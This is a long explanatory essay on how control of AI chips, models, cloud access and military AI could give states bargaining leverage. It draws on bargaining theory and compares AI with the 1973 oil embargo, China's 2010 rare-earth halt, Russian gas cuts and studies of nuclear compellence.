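# AI capability as bargaining power in international negotiation

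## What is bargaining power, and how could AI supply it?

Bargaining power is a party's ability to get terms closer to those it wants in a negotiation. Between states, it can come from wealth, armed force, allies, or control of something other states need. Governments have begun to treat artificial intelligence (AI) as another source. A few companies, nearly all of them in the United States and China, build the frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Building and running them takes large amounts of compute, the computing power that specialised chips provide. Other states want these models and chips for their economies, public services and armed forces. A state that hosts the developers (a producer state) may therefore be able to ask for something in return from a state that relies on them (a dependent state). It may also be able to alarm or reassure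 a rival through what it does with AI.

Most of the relevant theory predates modern AI. Economists and political scientists developed it for trade, nuclear weapons and banking networks, and it can be applied to AI with some care.

### How a fallback shapes a deal

A state has leverage when it can get a better deal because the other side would lose more without one. A party's fallback is what it gets if the negotiation fails. A party with a good fallback can walk away without losing much, and its counterpart has to take that into account.

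In 1950 the mathematician John Nash turned this intuition into a rule. Nash looked for a division of the gains that wastes nothing, treats identical parties alike, does not depend on the units in which anyone measures a party's payoff, and does not shift when options that nobody would have picked disappear. Only one division meets all of these conditions: the one that makes the product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks as large as possible. When the parties are sharing out a fixed sum, the rule comes down to simple arithmetic. Subtract both fallbacks from the value of the deal, and what remains is the surplus. Each side gets its own fallback plus half of the surplus:

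share of A = fallback of A + ½ × (value of the deal − fallback of A − fallback of B)

Suppose a supplier and a buyer can make a deal worth 100 in total. Without it, the supplier would have 10 and the buyer 20, so the deal creates a surplus of 70. Splitting this equally gives the supplier 10 + 35 = 45 and the buyer 20 + 35 = 55. A split of 50 each would not hold, because the supplier would lose 40 by walking away and the buyer only 30, so the buyer could press for more. At 45 and 55, each would lose 35, so neither could press harder than the other.

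Now suppose the buyer's substitute improves until it is worth 60. The surplus shrinks to 30, the supplier gets 25 and the buyer 75. The supplier's product is exactly as good as it was before. Two further cases, worked in the same way, complete the picture:

| Situation | Supplier's fallback | Buyer's fallback | Surplus | Supplier gets | Buyer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 20 | 70 | 45 | 55 |
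| Buyer finds a better substitute | 10 | 60 | 30 | 25 | 75 |
| Supplier finds another customer | 40 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Supplier makes the buyer's fallback worse | 10 | 0 | 90 | 55 | 45 |

Each point added to one side's fallback gives that side half a point more in the deal. If the two fallbacks add up to more than 100, there is no surplus to share, so the sides have no reason to make a deal.

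The rule makes assumptions that often fail in real diplomacy. It assumes that both sides bargain equally well. If the supplier negotiates better and takes 60 per cent of the surplus, the opening split becomes 52 and 48. It also assumes that each side knows the other's fallback. If the buyer's substitute is already worth 60 but the supplier still believes it is worth 20, the supplier will hold out for 45. That leaves the buyer 55, less than it can get alone, so the talks fail even though a deal could have left both better off. The rule also assumes that both sides will keep the bargain, which no court can guarantee between states. And nobody can measure what a frontier model is worth to a government in units like these. The rule is much more useful for predicting the direction in which a change pushes a deal than the size of the push.

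### Why unequal dependence gives power

In trade, a country's fallback is whatever it can manage without its partner. Albert Hirschman built a theory of national power on this point in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). David Baldwin's *Interdependence and power* (1980) highlights the theory's central step, which is that the influence country A acquires in country B through trade depends first on how much B gains from that trade, because B would lose that gain if A stopped trading. Suppose a small country does half its trade with a large neighbour, while the neighbour does a hundredth of its own trade with the small country. A rupture would be a nuisance for the large country but would cause a depression in the small one, so the large country can ask for favours that have nothing to do with trade.

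Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye refined the idea in the 1970s by separating sensitivity from vulnerability. A country is sensitive if events abroad affect it quickly. It is vulnerable if it would still suffer badly after changing its policies and looking for alternatives. Two countries may import the same share of their oil and feel the same shock when the price jumps. If one can switch to another fuel at moderate cost and the other cannot, only the second is badly vulnerable, and vulnerability, rather than sensitivity, worsens a country's fallback. Baldwin pointed out that this meaning of dependence is very old, citing a seventeenth-century complaint about relying on foreign countries for hemp. Keohane and Nye's chapter *Interdependence in World Politics* also warns the stronger side that a state under economic pressure may answer with force, as Japan did in 1941.

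Hirschman's second mechanism, the "supply effect", is that a state can use trade to build up stocks and shift its purchases to reliable partners. The economist Barry Eichengreen, in a column on interest.co.nz, found both mechanisms at work today. America's large market and lead in high technology gave Donald Trump leverage, while other states have been stockpiling rare earths and trying to make more of their own semiconductors. In Nash's terms, those states are spending money to improve their fallbacks before they need them.

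Economists David Yang of Harvard and Ernest Liu of Princeton recently tested Hirschman's predictions statistically, according to Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025). They measured how much geopolitical influence a country can exert by threatening to disrupt trade, and found that China has outsized influence over its trading partners while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest. The result covers trade as a whole, so it doesn't establish who has the advantage in AI, but it does show that a country can have a large economy without an equally strong bargaining position.

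### Why owning a resource is not the same as getting one's way

Power in a trade relationship often fails to produce a concession. Baldwin's 1979 article *Power Analysis and World Politics* calls this "the paradox of unrealized power". Observers at the time were asking how the United States could have failed in Vietnam, or why small allies had so much influence over large ones. One common answer was that the strong state had lacked skill or will. Baldwin instead compared the strong state to a player who "had a great bridge hand but happened to be playing poker". He thought the mistake usually lay with the observers, who had assumed that a resource useful for one purpose would be useful for another.

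Baldwin would not call anything a power resource without specifying who is trying to get whom to do what. Before the nineteenth century, neither oil nor uranium was a power resource, since nobody had a use for them. Aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons may deter a nuclear attack, but they were of little help in rescuing the *Pueblo*, the American naval vessel that North Korea seized in 1968. A nuclear arsenal can even be a handicap, since it makes it harder for a country to have one of its citizens elected Secretary-General of the United Nations. The owner of an oil field can sell it and buy a factory, but politics has no equivalent of money for converting one power resource into another. Baldwin accepted that some resources convert better than others, and ranked money, time, information and a reputation for credible threats and promises near the top.

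AI is a general-purpose technology, but being useful for many tasks does not by itself make it useful in many negotiations. A model that can write a ministry's software and find flaws in a rival's networks gives its owner two different things to bargain with, but neither obviously helps in a dispute over fishing rights.

States try to get around this through issue linkage, making a deal on one matter depend on concessions in another. Suppose a producer state wants a naval base, which it values at 30 and which would cost the host country 10. The host wants AI chips, which it values at 40. Supplying them would cost the producer state 15, because it worries about leaks to a rival. Taken separately, each request would require one government to give something for nothing. If the two are linked, the producer state gains 15 and the host gains 30. Here the AI chips serve as a bargaining chip, something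 a state holds or builds that it is willing to give up, limit or share in return for a concession. The linkage works because each side values what it receives more than what it gives. If the host cared little for AI or had another supplier, linking the two matters would not get the producer state its base.

### Threats, promises and assurance

Linkage can also take the form of a threat. The standard terms for threats come from the economist Thomas Schelling, and War Room's *How Much for the Pen*, a US Army War College discussion of Schelling, defines the two basic ones. Deterrence is a threat meant to prevent an action, while compellence is a threat meant to make an opponent act or stop something already begun. For example, warning a country that its chip supplies will end if it invades its neighbour is deterrence, and warning that they will end unless it withdraws is compellence.

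Both differ from what Schelling called brute force, in which a state takes what it wants regardless of what the victim chooses. *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for military practitioners, complained that a draft of American joint doctrine had attached the word "compellence" to brute force, reversing its meaning. The difference matters for AI export controls, which legally require suppliers to obtain a government licence before providing goods, software or access to foreigners. If nothing the rival does would persuade the government to grant the licence, the control may well hold the rival back, but it cannot win a concession.

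Schelling argued in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that threatened harm has to appear contingent on the victim's behaviour. The threat needs a matching assurance that a party which complies will escape the harm, because someone who expects to suffer either way has no reason to give in. Schelling added that the two sides' interests must not be wholly opposed. If each valued the other's pain above all else, they would go on hurting each other.

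*Credible Commitments*, a text on strategic moves, defines a threat as a pledge to penalize an opponent for acting against one's wishes and a promise as a pledge to reward an opponent for complying. Both are conditional, but they burden the government that makes them in different circumstances. A government that threatens to cut off AI exports must lose the sales or back down if the threat fails, while one that offers exports for a concession must deliver them if the offer succeeds. In both cases the other side must believe the pledge, and Schelling stressed in *The Art of Commitment* that having the capability is not enough to make a pledge believable.

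### Control of a network

Hirschman, Keohane and Nye wrote mainly about what one country could do to another by breaking off their relationship. A target can often escape such pressure by turning to a third country. In *Weaponised Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Farrell and Newman described a form of power that is harder to escape. Networks of finance, information and production tend to grow around a few hubs, because each new user gains most by joining the hub that everyone else already uses. A state with authority over a hub can deny others access, which Farrell and Newman called the chokepoint effect, and can also monitor what passes through, which they called the panopticon effect. More generally, a chokepoint is a link in a supply chain or network that few actors control and others cannot quickly replace.

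Farrell and Newman's main example is SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. European and American banks created it in the 1970s for their own convenience. By 2016 it served about 11,000 financial institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed SWIFT's records and used them to trace the financing of terrorism. SWIFT could hardly refuse, because it kept a duplicate set of the records in Virginia. In 2012 the European Union, prompted by American pressure and its own concern about Iran's nuclear programme, barred financial messaging services from serving sanctioned Iranian banks, and SWIFT disconnected them. Restoring the connection became a central point in the nuclear negotiations. Iran's foreign minister, Javad Zarif, treated it as a top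 priority, and the 2015 agreement included it. Farrell and Newman argued that if the United States and Europe had been able to close only their own markets, Iran could have found other financial partners.

To gain bargaining power from a hub on its territory, a state also needs laws and agencies that let it give orders to whoever runs the hub. Europe had SWIFT's headquarters, but its financial regulation was split among many bodies, so it acted only when its governments agreed and the United States pushed. The American government could collect vast amounts of internet data from companies on its soil, but it lacked the domestic institutions to cut whole countries off the internet. Several administrations also thought an open internet served American interests better.

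The panopticon effect can help a state in bargaining by revealing its counterpart's real position. In the failed negotiation above, the supplier asked for 45 because it did not know how good the buyer's substitute had become. A state with this kind of information is less likely to make that mistake and better able to call a bluff. A company that runs AI models for foreign ministries and firms could in principle give its home government this information, although law, contracts and technical safeguards may prevent it.

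### What a state can control in AI

"Control of AI" covers at least six different things, and they behave very differently in a negotiation. One useful test is what the other side still has on the day after a cut-off:

| Layer | What the state controls | What the other side keeps after a cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | The machines that make advanced chips, with their parts and servicing | Installed machines, for as long as they run without support |
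| Chips | Sales of the processors that train and run models | Every chip already delivered |
| Cloud compute | Rented use of chips in someone else's data centre | Its own data and software, but no computing power |
| Model weights | The numbers that make up a trained model | A complete working copy, if it ever had one |
| Access to a running model | Use over a network, while the developer holds the weights | Past outputs only |
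| The state's own military or cyber use | What the state itself does with AI | Not applicable, since nothing has changed hands |

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) explains why governments have focused on hardware. Data, algorithms and trained models are intangible and can be copied without depriving anyone else of them, so they spread easily and are hard for governments to contain. Chips are physical objects, so governments can detect large clusters of them by their size and power use, exclude particular buyers, and count how many are sold. A handful of firms also dominate several steps in making them.

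Concentration varies widely from layer to layer. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of squared market shares, which Hirschman introduced in 1945. The index reaches 10,000 when one supplier has the whole market, and American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Akimitsu put the index at about 1,150 for the use of frontier models, 1,410 for cloud platforms, 4,174 for the fast memory that AI chips need, 8,100 for advanced chip packaging and 10,000 for the most advanced lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon. These inputs make up so little of the final product's cost that a higher price for one of them hardly matters, and the danger to a buyer is losing the input altogether.

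These figures can't be applied directly to diplomacy, because they mostly count companies and negotiations take place between states. A dozen competing model developers give a customer plenty of choice, but that choice disappears if their governments all impose the same restriction. The only company that makes the most advanced lithography machines is Dutch, and the leader in advanced packaging is Taiwanese. The United States therefore needs help from other governments, or legal reach over foreign firms, to use those chokepoints, much as it needed Europe's help with SWIFT.

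The location of data centres also affects bargaining power, because a producer state that builds abroad to gain influence may give some of it to the host. In late 2024, analysts at the Carnegie Endowment described the worry that a country hosting American data centres could use its physical access to steal model weights, or could seize the site if a major breakthrough looked close, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956.

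### Four routes to leverage

A state can try to use these layers to win concessions in four ways. Two involve other states' access to AI, and two involve the producer state's own capability.

Withholding access means refusing or ending the supply of equipment, chips, computing services or models, or threatening to. Its force depends on how much worse off the dependent state would be without the supply, and so almost entirely on substitutes. Marciniak observed in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) that smaller models, rented cloud capacity and open-weight models (those whose weights the developer has published) have lowered some barriers to using AI without ending the dependence on advanced chips. The same threat could therefore be weak when applied to models but strong when applied to chips. If the threat fails, companies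 in the state that made it also lose customers.

A state can also offer access to the same goods as an inducement. An offer adds to the value of a deal, whereas a threat makes the absence of a deal worse, and offers lend themselves to issue linkage. The Carnegie analysts distinguished three American approaches to AI exports: control, which would keep the best technology within a small circle of allies; diffusion, which would sell it widely and fast; and leverage, which would use exports to extract geopolitical and technological concessions. Only leverage makes access depend on what the other government does. A state may have sound security or commercial reasons for never selling, or for selling to anyone, but neither policy gives the other government a reason to change its behavior.

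A state can use its AI capability without any trade between the parties. It may use AI in its armed forces, intelligence services or cyber operations, or let others see that it could. If this leaves an opponent worse off without an agreement, it works like the last row of the bargaining table, where lowering the buyer's fallback from 20 to 0 raised the supplier's share from 45 to 55. AI may also improve a state's own fallback by making it safer or richer without the deal, or help it judge the other side's fallback more accurately. Deterrence, compellence and assurance apply fully here, since a government that expects an attack whatever it does has little reason to concede anything.

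A state can also bargain by offering to slow, cap or give up some AI development or use in return for a matching limit or a concession elsewhere. The offer has value only if the other side fears the capability, so a state may build a capability partly to trade it away. The surplus from such a deal consists of the harms and expenses that both sides avoid, such as an accident, an attack or the cost of an arms race. A promise of restraint is harder to check than a shipment of chips, and the side that accepts it has to judge whether the other has really kept it.

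## Is AI like oil, gas or rare minerals as a source of leverage?

Resource cut-offs have a more mixed record as leverage than the 1973 oil embargo suggests, and AI differs from oil in ways that sometimes help the supplier and sometimes the buyer. Arguments about AI as leverage often start from that embargo, in which Arab producers disrupted industrial economies by withholding fuel. By analogy, a state that controls chips or frontier models might be able to do something similar.

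### What makes an asset strategic

Governments have called so many goods "strategic" that the word no longer narrows anything down. The political scientists Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, offered a way to decide which assets deserve the attention of a country's leaders. They multiply three factors:

strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is the asset's economic or military usefulness. An externality is a cost or benefit that the company or military service making a decision gives too little weight because it falls on someone else. Nationalization is the extent to which this cost or benefit falls on one country and not on its rivals.

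Because the factors multiply, a zero on any of them makes the product zero. Infantry units cannot do without the M240 machine gun, but most countries can easily build or buy one, so its supply needs no attention from a head of government. The international fusion project ITER fails because the 35 nations taking part will all share the gains, even though any competitor would face enormous barriers to entry. Aircraft engines score high on every factor: they matter, newcomers struggle to make them even with state support, and the advantage stays with the countries that can already make them.

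Ding and Dafoe traced these externalities to three "logics". Under the cumulative logic, experience, scale or large upfront costs protect whoever is already ahead. The infrastructure logic covers assets that improve a whole economy or military, as railways did in nineteenth-century America, but don't benefit any single investor enough for that investor to pay for them. The dependency logic applies where a good has few suppliers and few substitutes, so buyers can be cut off. In the First World War, for example, Germany needed nitrates for explosives, but Chile produced almost 80 per cent of the world's supply and the British navy stopped the shipments.

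Dependency comes closest of the three to Hirschman's idea of leverage. The other two affect bargaining less directly: cumulative advantages keep the buyer from developing a substitute, and infrastructure effects increase what it would lose over the years. Ding and Dafoe also distinguished dependency from advanced technologies, such as nuclear weapons, that a state does not have to keep buying. A supplier can only cut off something the buyer still needs from it, and this limit matters a great deal for AI models.

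Oil fits all three logics. Before the First World War, Winston Churchill had to decide whether to convert the British navy from coal to oil. Oil would give the ships more speed and range, but Britain had plenty of coal and would have to import its oil from distant countries. A government considering foreign AI for its public services faces much the same choice.

Ding and Dafoe thought the infrastructure logic mattered most for AI. They compared AI to electricity, whose benefits took decades and many further inventions to arrive, and thought dependency had received disproportionate attention. They pointed out that the logics can conflict. American firms had about half of the world market for chipmaking equipment, so the US government could exploit China's dependence by blocking sales. But European and Japanese competitors could then take the lost orders and use the revenue to improve their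 position.

If most of AI's benefits lie years ahead, a country that loses access today mainly gives up future growth, which may not much worry a government facing an election soon. This argument is weaker now than in 2021 because firms and ministries have begun to rely on AI models for daily work.

### The Arab oil embargo of 1973–74

In October 1973, during the war that Egypt and Syria had launched against Israel, Arab oil producers stopped shipments to the United States and the Netherlands. They also began cutting total production, planning a further 5 per cent cut each month, so that the embargoed countries could not replace the oil by buying elsewhere. They wanted Israel to leave the territories it had captured in 1967, the "legitimate rights" of the Palestinians to be respected, and the status of Jerusalem to change.

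The same producers had tried an embargo in 1967 and failed. Yergin (2023), in *The 1973 Oil Crisis*, explains that the United States had idle wells it could open at that time. By the autumn of 1973, spare capacity in the world market had shrunk to about 1 per cent. The embargo and production cuts removed a net 9 per cent of total supply, or 14 per cent of internationally traded oil. Nobody knew these figures at the time, and buyers scrambled for cargoes. The price of a barrel rose from $1.80 in 1970 to $11.65 in December 1973. Sources disagree about how much of that rise the embargo caused. Phenomenal World (2023) called the embargo unrelated to the dramatic price increases, while Licklider (1988), in *The Power of Oil*, held that the apparent shortage helped OPEC, the wider oil cartel, push prices up.

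The Arab oil embargo was hard to target at particular countries. Arab oil made up only 6.1 per cent of America's total supply in 1972, according to the Observer Research Foundation's *Energy As Weapon*, so the producers pressured Europe and Japan in the hope that these allies would press Washington. Oil companies also quietly redirected cargoes, and the embargoed Dutch lost no more of their supply than their neighbours did.

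Licklider studied what five target governments conceded. The Netherlands signed a European declaration calling on Israel to end its occupation, but remained under embargo. The producers apparently asked Japan, the most dependent of the five, to break diplomatic and economic ties with Israel, give the Arab states military assistance, and press the United States to change its policy. Japan met none of these demands. It threatened to "reconsider" its policy towards Israel and promised up to $3.3 billion in aid, although it seems not to have kept many of those promises. The producers still reclassified it as friendly on 25 December. The only change Licklider found that might have gone beyond rhetoric was that European governments refused to let American aircraft use their bases to resupply Israel.

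To explain this, Licklider used three conditions from the researcher Håkan Wiberg. A sanction has to deny the target the good, the loss has to damage the target's economy, and the damage has to change its policy. The oil weapon caused alarm but largely failed to change policy. No prominent politician in the five countries seems to have changed position on the Arab-Israeli conflict, and no significant party attacked its government for failing to cope. All five countries later moved towards the Arab position in their public statements, but Licklider attributed this mostly to the new wealth of the oil exporters, which had become important customers. He thought future sanctions were unlikely to enrich the countries imposing them in this way.

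Other scholars thought the embargo had worked. The historian Walter Laqueur wrote in 1974 that it had an enormous impact on West European policy. Klaus Knorr counted the events of 1973 among four successful cases of economic coercion, although he was sceptical about the embargo's own contribution.

The American case is the hardest to judge. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, negotiated the separation of Egyptian and Israeli forces in January 1974 and began similar work on the Syrian front. Origins' *The Yom Kippur War and the OPEC Oil Embargo* says these efforts, along with an offer of new weapons to Saudi Arabia in March, helped end the embargo. Kissinger (1974), in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, advised President Nixon to say that the producers had lifted it "without condition". Governments rarely admit to giving way under pressure, so such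 public statements are poor evidence. Still, Licklider makes a strong point that Washington had settled on the substance of its policy well before 1973, and the embargo probably affected the urgency of American diplomacy more than its aims. Graf (2012), in *Making Use of the "Oil Weapon"*, objected to scoring the embargo as a success or failure at all, because both sides kept redefining its purpose.

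The embargo much more clearly led buyers to improve their fallback if supplies were cut off. Industrial countries founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) in November 1974, and its members agreed to hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports (IEA, 2015). When war in the Middle East nearly halted traffic through the Strait of Hormuz in March 2026, members agreed to release 400 million barrels, compared with 183 million in 2022, according to Bloomberg's *IEA to Release Record 400 Million Barrels From Oil Reserves* (2026). Importers also used less oil than they otherwise would have. The Oxford Institute for Energy Studies' *The Oil Weapon* warned exporters that an embargo may multiply their revenue at first but will later shrink it, because frightened customers pay for efficiency and other fuels, even expensive ones. Oil's share of the world's energy has fallen from half in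 1973 to about a third now.

### China's rare earths in 2010

Rare earths are metals that manufacturers need in small amounts for magnets, motors and electronics. In 2010 China produced more than 90 per cent of them. That September a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coastguard vessels near islands that both countries claim. Japan arrested the captain, and China demanded his release. About two weeks after the collision, traders reported that Chinese customs officers had stopped rare-earth shipments to Japan. Japanese prosecutors released the captain on 24 September, and shipments returned to normal towards the end of the year.

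China got the specific thing it asked for within days, which looks like a much better result than the Arab producers achieved, but the halt in exports may not explain it. The halt had hardly begun when Japan gave way, and few factories could have run short by then. China was also applying other pressure: it had suspended high-level contacts and detained four Japanese employees of a construction company. Beijing denied ordering an embargo at all, and it had already cut its export quota for all countries in July, before the collision. Alastair Iain Johnston, in *How New and Assertive Is China's New Assertiveness?* (2013), looked at Japanese port data, found no uniform fall in arrivals, and questioned the usual account.

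*Market Structure and Economic Sanctions* (2021), by Eugene Gholz and Llewelyn Hughes, focuses more on how quickly companies adjusted. Users drew on inventories and found ways to use less, while some Chinese exporters got around the rules. Japan's government paid for research into substitutes and backed Lynas, an Australian mining company. Japan, the United States and the European Union also challenged China's export quotas at the World Trade Organization and won in 2014.

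This adaptation did not last everywhere. Prices fell after 2011, new mines struggled to compete, and the main American producer went bankrupt in 2015. China still has about 90 per cent of the world's rare earth refining capacity, and used it as leverage again in 2025 in its trade dispute with Washington. A substitute that makes sense during a crisis may lose money afterwards, and the supplier's leverage can return unless a government keeps paying for the substitute.

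### Russian gas in 2021–22

Russia supplied about 45 per cent of the European Union's gas imports in 2021. In the second half of the year Gazprom, the state-controlled exporter, sold little beyond its long-term contracts and left its European storage sites unusually empty. Fatih Birol, head of the International Energy Agency, accused Russia of holding back gas it could have delivered, which Russia denied. At the time, Russia was seeking approval for Nord Stream 2, a new pipeline to Germany.

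After invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia demanded payment for its gas in roubles. It cut off Poland and Bulgaria in April, then Finland and several companies elsewhere. Gazprom reduced flows through Nord Stream 1, the main pipeline to Germany, to 40 per cent of capacity in June, 20 per cent in July and nothing by early September. Gazprom blamed faulty turbines, but the Kremlin's spokesman linked full supplies to the lifting of sanctions. Over the year, Russian pipeline deliveries to the EU fell by more than half.

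Some large buyers, including Italy's Eni, opened rouble accounts, so Russia got some of what it wanted on payment. It did not get sanctions relief, and European governments kept arming Ukraine. Yergin judged that Russia had tried to split the coalition behind Ukraine and failed. The cuts could be called a partial success only on the basis of the damage they did, which included record prices, closed factories, and hundreds of billions of euros in support for households and firms. In Wiberg's terms, Russia cleared the first two hurdles but not the third. Explosions then disabled Nord Stream 1 in September, so Russia could no longer offer to reopen it in exchange for concessions.

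Europe bought liquefied gas by ship and cut its gas use. Germany opened its first liquefied gas import terminal ten months after Russia invaded Ukraine. By 2023 Russia's share of the EU's pipeline gas imports had dropped from over 40 per cent to about 8 per cent, and Gazprom reported its first annual loss in more than twenty years.

Gas sent by pipeline is far easier to withhold from a chosen country than oil shipped by tanker, yet Russia achieved less with gas than China seems to have achieved with a few weeks of uncertain rare-earth deliveries. This is probably largely because Russia's demand was bigger. Japan lost some pride by releasing a Chinese fishing captain, while abandoning Ukraine would have affected the security of every government in Europe. Predictions of what AI leverage can achieve should therefore consider how much the other side would be giving up, as well as how much it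 would suffer.

### How chips, weights and access differ from resources

AI resembles a natural resource in some layers and hardly at all in others, so a single answer for all of them makes little sense.

| Property | Oil and gas | Rare earths | AI chips | Model weights | Access to a running model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the supplier exclude one user? | Oil: poorly. Pipeline gas: yes | Partly; traders resell | Partly; buyers can smuggle chips or rent them abroad | Only until a copy gets out | Yes, though users may hide behind intermediaries |
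| Does use consume it? | Yes | No, but it ends up inside products | No; chips wear out over years | No | Each request takes computing time; the model remains |
| Can the buyer stockpile it? | Yes, at some expense | Yes, quite easily | Yes, but the stock ages | One copy is enough | No |
| Can the buyer copy it? | No | No | Only by building an advanced industry | Yes, almost for free | Not directly, but outputs can help train another model |
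| How long does a substitute take? | Weeks for another oil seller; months or years for pipelines and fuels | Years for mines and refineries | Years for advanced production | No time for a holder; otherwise, until a rival model appears | Days or months, if a comparable model is on offer |
| Does it lose value with age? | No | No | Yes | Yes | The provider keeps it current |
| Who owns it? | Mostly states and state companies | Mostly Chinese companies under state control | Private makers, then the buyer | Private developers, unless published | Private developers and cloud companies |

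Stopping the sale of chips is more like stopping the sale of drilling rigs than stopping the sale of oil. The buyer can keep using the machines it has, but it loses growth. Suppose two countries each have 100 units of compute and expect to double that every year. If one of them can get no more chips for two years, it will still have 100 units when the other has 400. The loss is almost invisible in the first week, so a cutoff may work better for slowing a rival down than for winning a quick concession.

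Stockpiled AI chips also lose their usefulness faster than stockpiled oil. Oil in an IEA reserve is as useful after five years as on the first day. Marciniak notes that AI processors lose value quickly as more efficient generations replace them, and that some suit only particular software. A government can buy extra chips before an expected cut-off, but they will fall behind newer chips that it can no longer buy.

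Suppliers in the chip industry are harder to replace than suppliers of oil. Chip production can involve more than a thousand steps and, for some circuits, as many as 500 specialised chemicals. Marciniak points out that even a cheap chemical can hold up production if it must be very pure and customers take a long time to approve a new source. Rare earths were in a similar position in 2010, when a small part of manufacturers' costs suddenly became very important.

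Model weights have no good counterpart among natural resources because any holder can copy them. In Ding and Dafoe's terms, they are much closer to a technology that a state acquires once than to a fuel it must keep importing. The developer's home state has leverage before it lets others obtain the weights and very little afterwards, apart from control over newer versions. If the weights are published, the state also cannot choose who receives them.

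Access to a running model is the closest AI equivalent to pipeline gas, except that the customer can't store it. A provider can disconnect a single ministry or company within minutes, and everything that customer used the model for stops. Owning chips may not help immediately, and Marciniak treats control over cloud access as a separate bottleneck. But Germany needed ships and a terminal to replace Russian gas, while a customer that can get a comparable model may only have to move its software and retest it. Switching can take much longer if the customer has built its systems around one provider, and it may be impossible if every good alternative comes from states that have joined the cut-off.

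Arab governments controlled their oil and gained from the higher price. A government that restricts AI exports, however, mostly gives orders to private companies, which lose customers and may lobby against the policy. The restrictions cost these companies little when chips are scarce, because other buyers will take the stock, but they cost more once supply catches up with demand.

### Is AI supply more concentrated?

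Some people think AI gives its suppliers more coercive power than commodities did. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* argues that most commodity trade is spread among many sellers, while a handful of companies, and sometimes one person, can grant or withdraw access to AI at will. Its example is Elon Musk's control over Starlink, the satellite internet service that Ukrainian forces have relied on. It also reports that American institutions produced 40 notable AI models in 2025, while European institutions produced three.

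The article draws too sharp a contrast between AI and commodities. It also mentions China's hold on rare-earth refining and the fifth of the world's daily oil and gas supply that passes through the Strait of Hormuz, and neither supply looks very diffuse. The contrast is more convincing for the most advanced chips, whose buyers have fewer alternative suppliers than an oil importer had in 1973.

The main reply is that software spreads. According to Marciniak, the gap between leading closed and open-weight models narrowed substantially on several benchmarks in 2024, while running a model became cheaper. Ding and Dafoe expected that even advanced militaries would struggle to keep a lead in applications built on open civilian research, such as image recognition, but thought complex weapon systems would be harder to imitate. This reply is weaker against a threat to withhold a frontier model that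 has no open-weight equal, and it does not address dependence on chips.

Just Security recommends copying the response to the oil crisis, with agreements among like-minded states to guarantee access and reduce the risk of a cut-off. But a country can't stockpile access to a frontier model as it can 90 days' supply of oil. The nearest equivalent would be spare computing capacity on friendly territory, an open-weight model good enough to take over essential services, and staff who have practised making the switch. The chips and models would need regular replacement, and the backup model would probably be weaker than the one the country had lost, but it could keep hospitals and tax offices open while the government negotiated.

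## Is AI like military power as a source of leverage?

Superior weapons have won fewer concessions than one might expect, and scholars still disagree about whether nuclear superiority helps at all. Stronger forces can make it more dangerous for the other side to go without a deal, and AI could add to that danger. AI-backed threats are too recent to study statistically, so the best evidence comes from nuclear crises and Cold War arms control.

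### Do nuclear weapons win concessions?

*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013) concluded that nuclear weapons are unusually poor tools of compellence, whatever they do for deterrence. *Standoffs*, a chapter of their 2017 book, gives a fuller account, using Sechser's dataset of 210 compellent threats that states made between 1918 and 2001. In each case, one or more challengers demanded a change in the status quo and threatened force. States made some threats jointly, so the dataset contains 242 challenger-target pairs, and the challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of them. A threat counts as a success only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force.

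| What Sechser and Fuhrmann measured | Nuclear challengers | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Threats that succeeded | 20% | 32% (non-nuclear challengers) |
| Threats that succeeded when only the challenger had nuclear weapons | 16% | 33% (all other threats) |
| Estimated chance of success, other factors being equal | 29% | 41% (non-nuclear challengers) |
| The same estimate for non-nuclear targets only | 24% | 40% (non-nuclear challengers) |
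| Challengers that made a show of force | 78% | 74% (non-nuclear challengers) |

The "other factors" include the balance of conventional forces, the stakes and the history of conflict between the two states. Once Sechser and Fuhrmann controlled for them, the gap between 29 and 41 per cent was not statistically significant. They found no sign that owning nuclear weapons makes threats more effective, but their study doesn't show that it makes threats less effective either. The result held when they compared the sizes of the two arsenals, and when they counted partial compliance or limited fighting as success.

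They gave three reasons. Nuclear weapons are useless for seizing a city that the attacker wants intact. Using them would bring sanctions and isolation and encourage other states to build their own. And a state making a compellent threat is rarely fighting for its survival, so its opponent doubts that it would accept those consequences. Iran could have released the American embassy hostages in 1979 without weakening its own security, but it kept them despite facing a nuclear superpower.

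Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, came to a very different conclusion, that the side with the larger arsenal has an advantage in a nuclear crisis. In brinkmanship, neither side would choose a nuclear war, but each can take steps that make one more likely, until one of them backs down. Kroenig argued that the side with the larger arsenal expects to suffer less in a war and can therefore tolerate more risk. Suppose that each side would lose 10 by giving way, and that in a nuclear war the stronger side would lose 60 and the weaker side 100. The stronger side would accept a risk of war of up to about 17 per cent rather than give way, and the weaker side only 10 per cent. Kroenig tested this on crises between nuclear-armed states and found that the side with more warheads won more often.

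The two studies differ partly because they count different events. Kroenig used the International Crisis Behavior dataset, and *Standoffs* reports that about 85 per cent of the cases in that dataset contain no coercive threat. In 1964, for example, American aircraft carried Belgian paratroopers to the Congo to rescue hostages. The Soviet Union denounced the operation, and the dataset records an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although neither government had threatened the other. Studies using such data also often count the 1991 Gulf War as a success for the American-led coalition, although the coalition's threat failed and it had to drive Iraq out of Kuwait by force.

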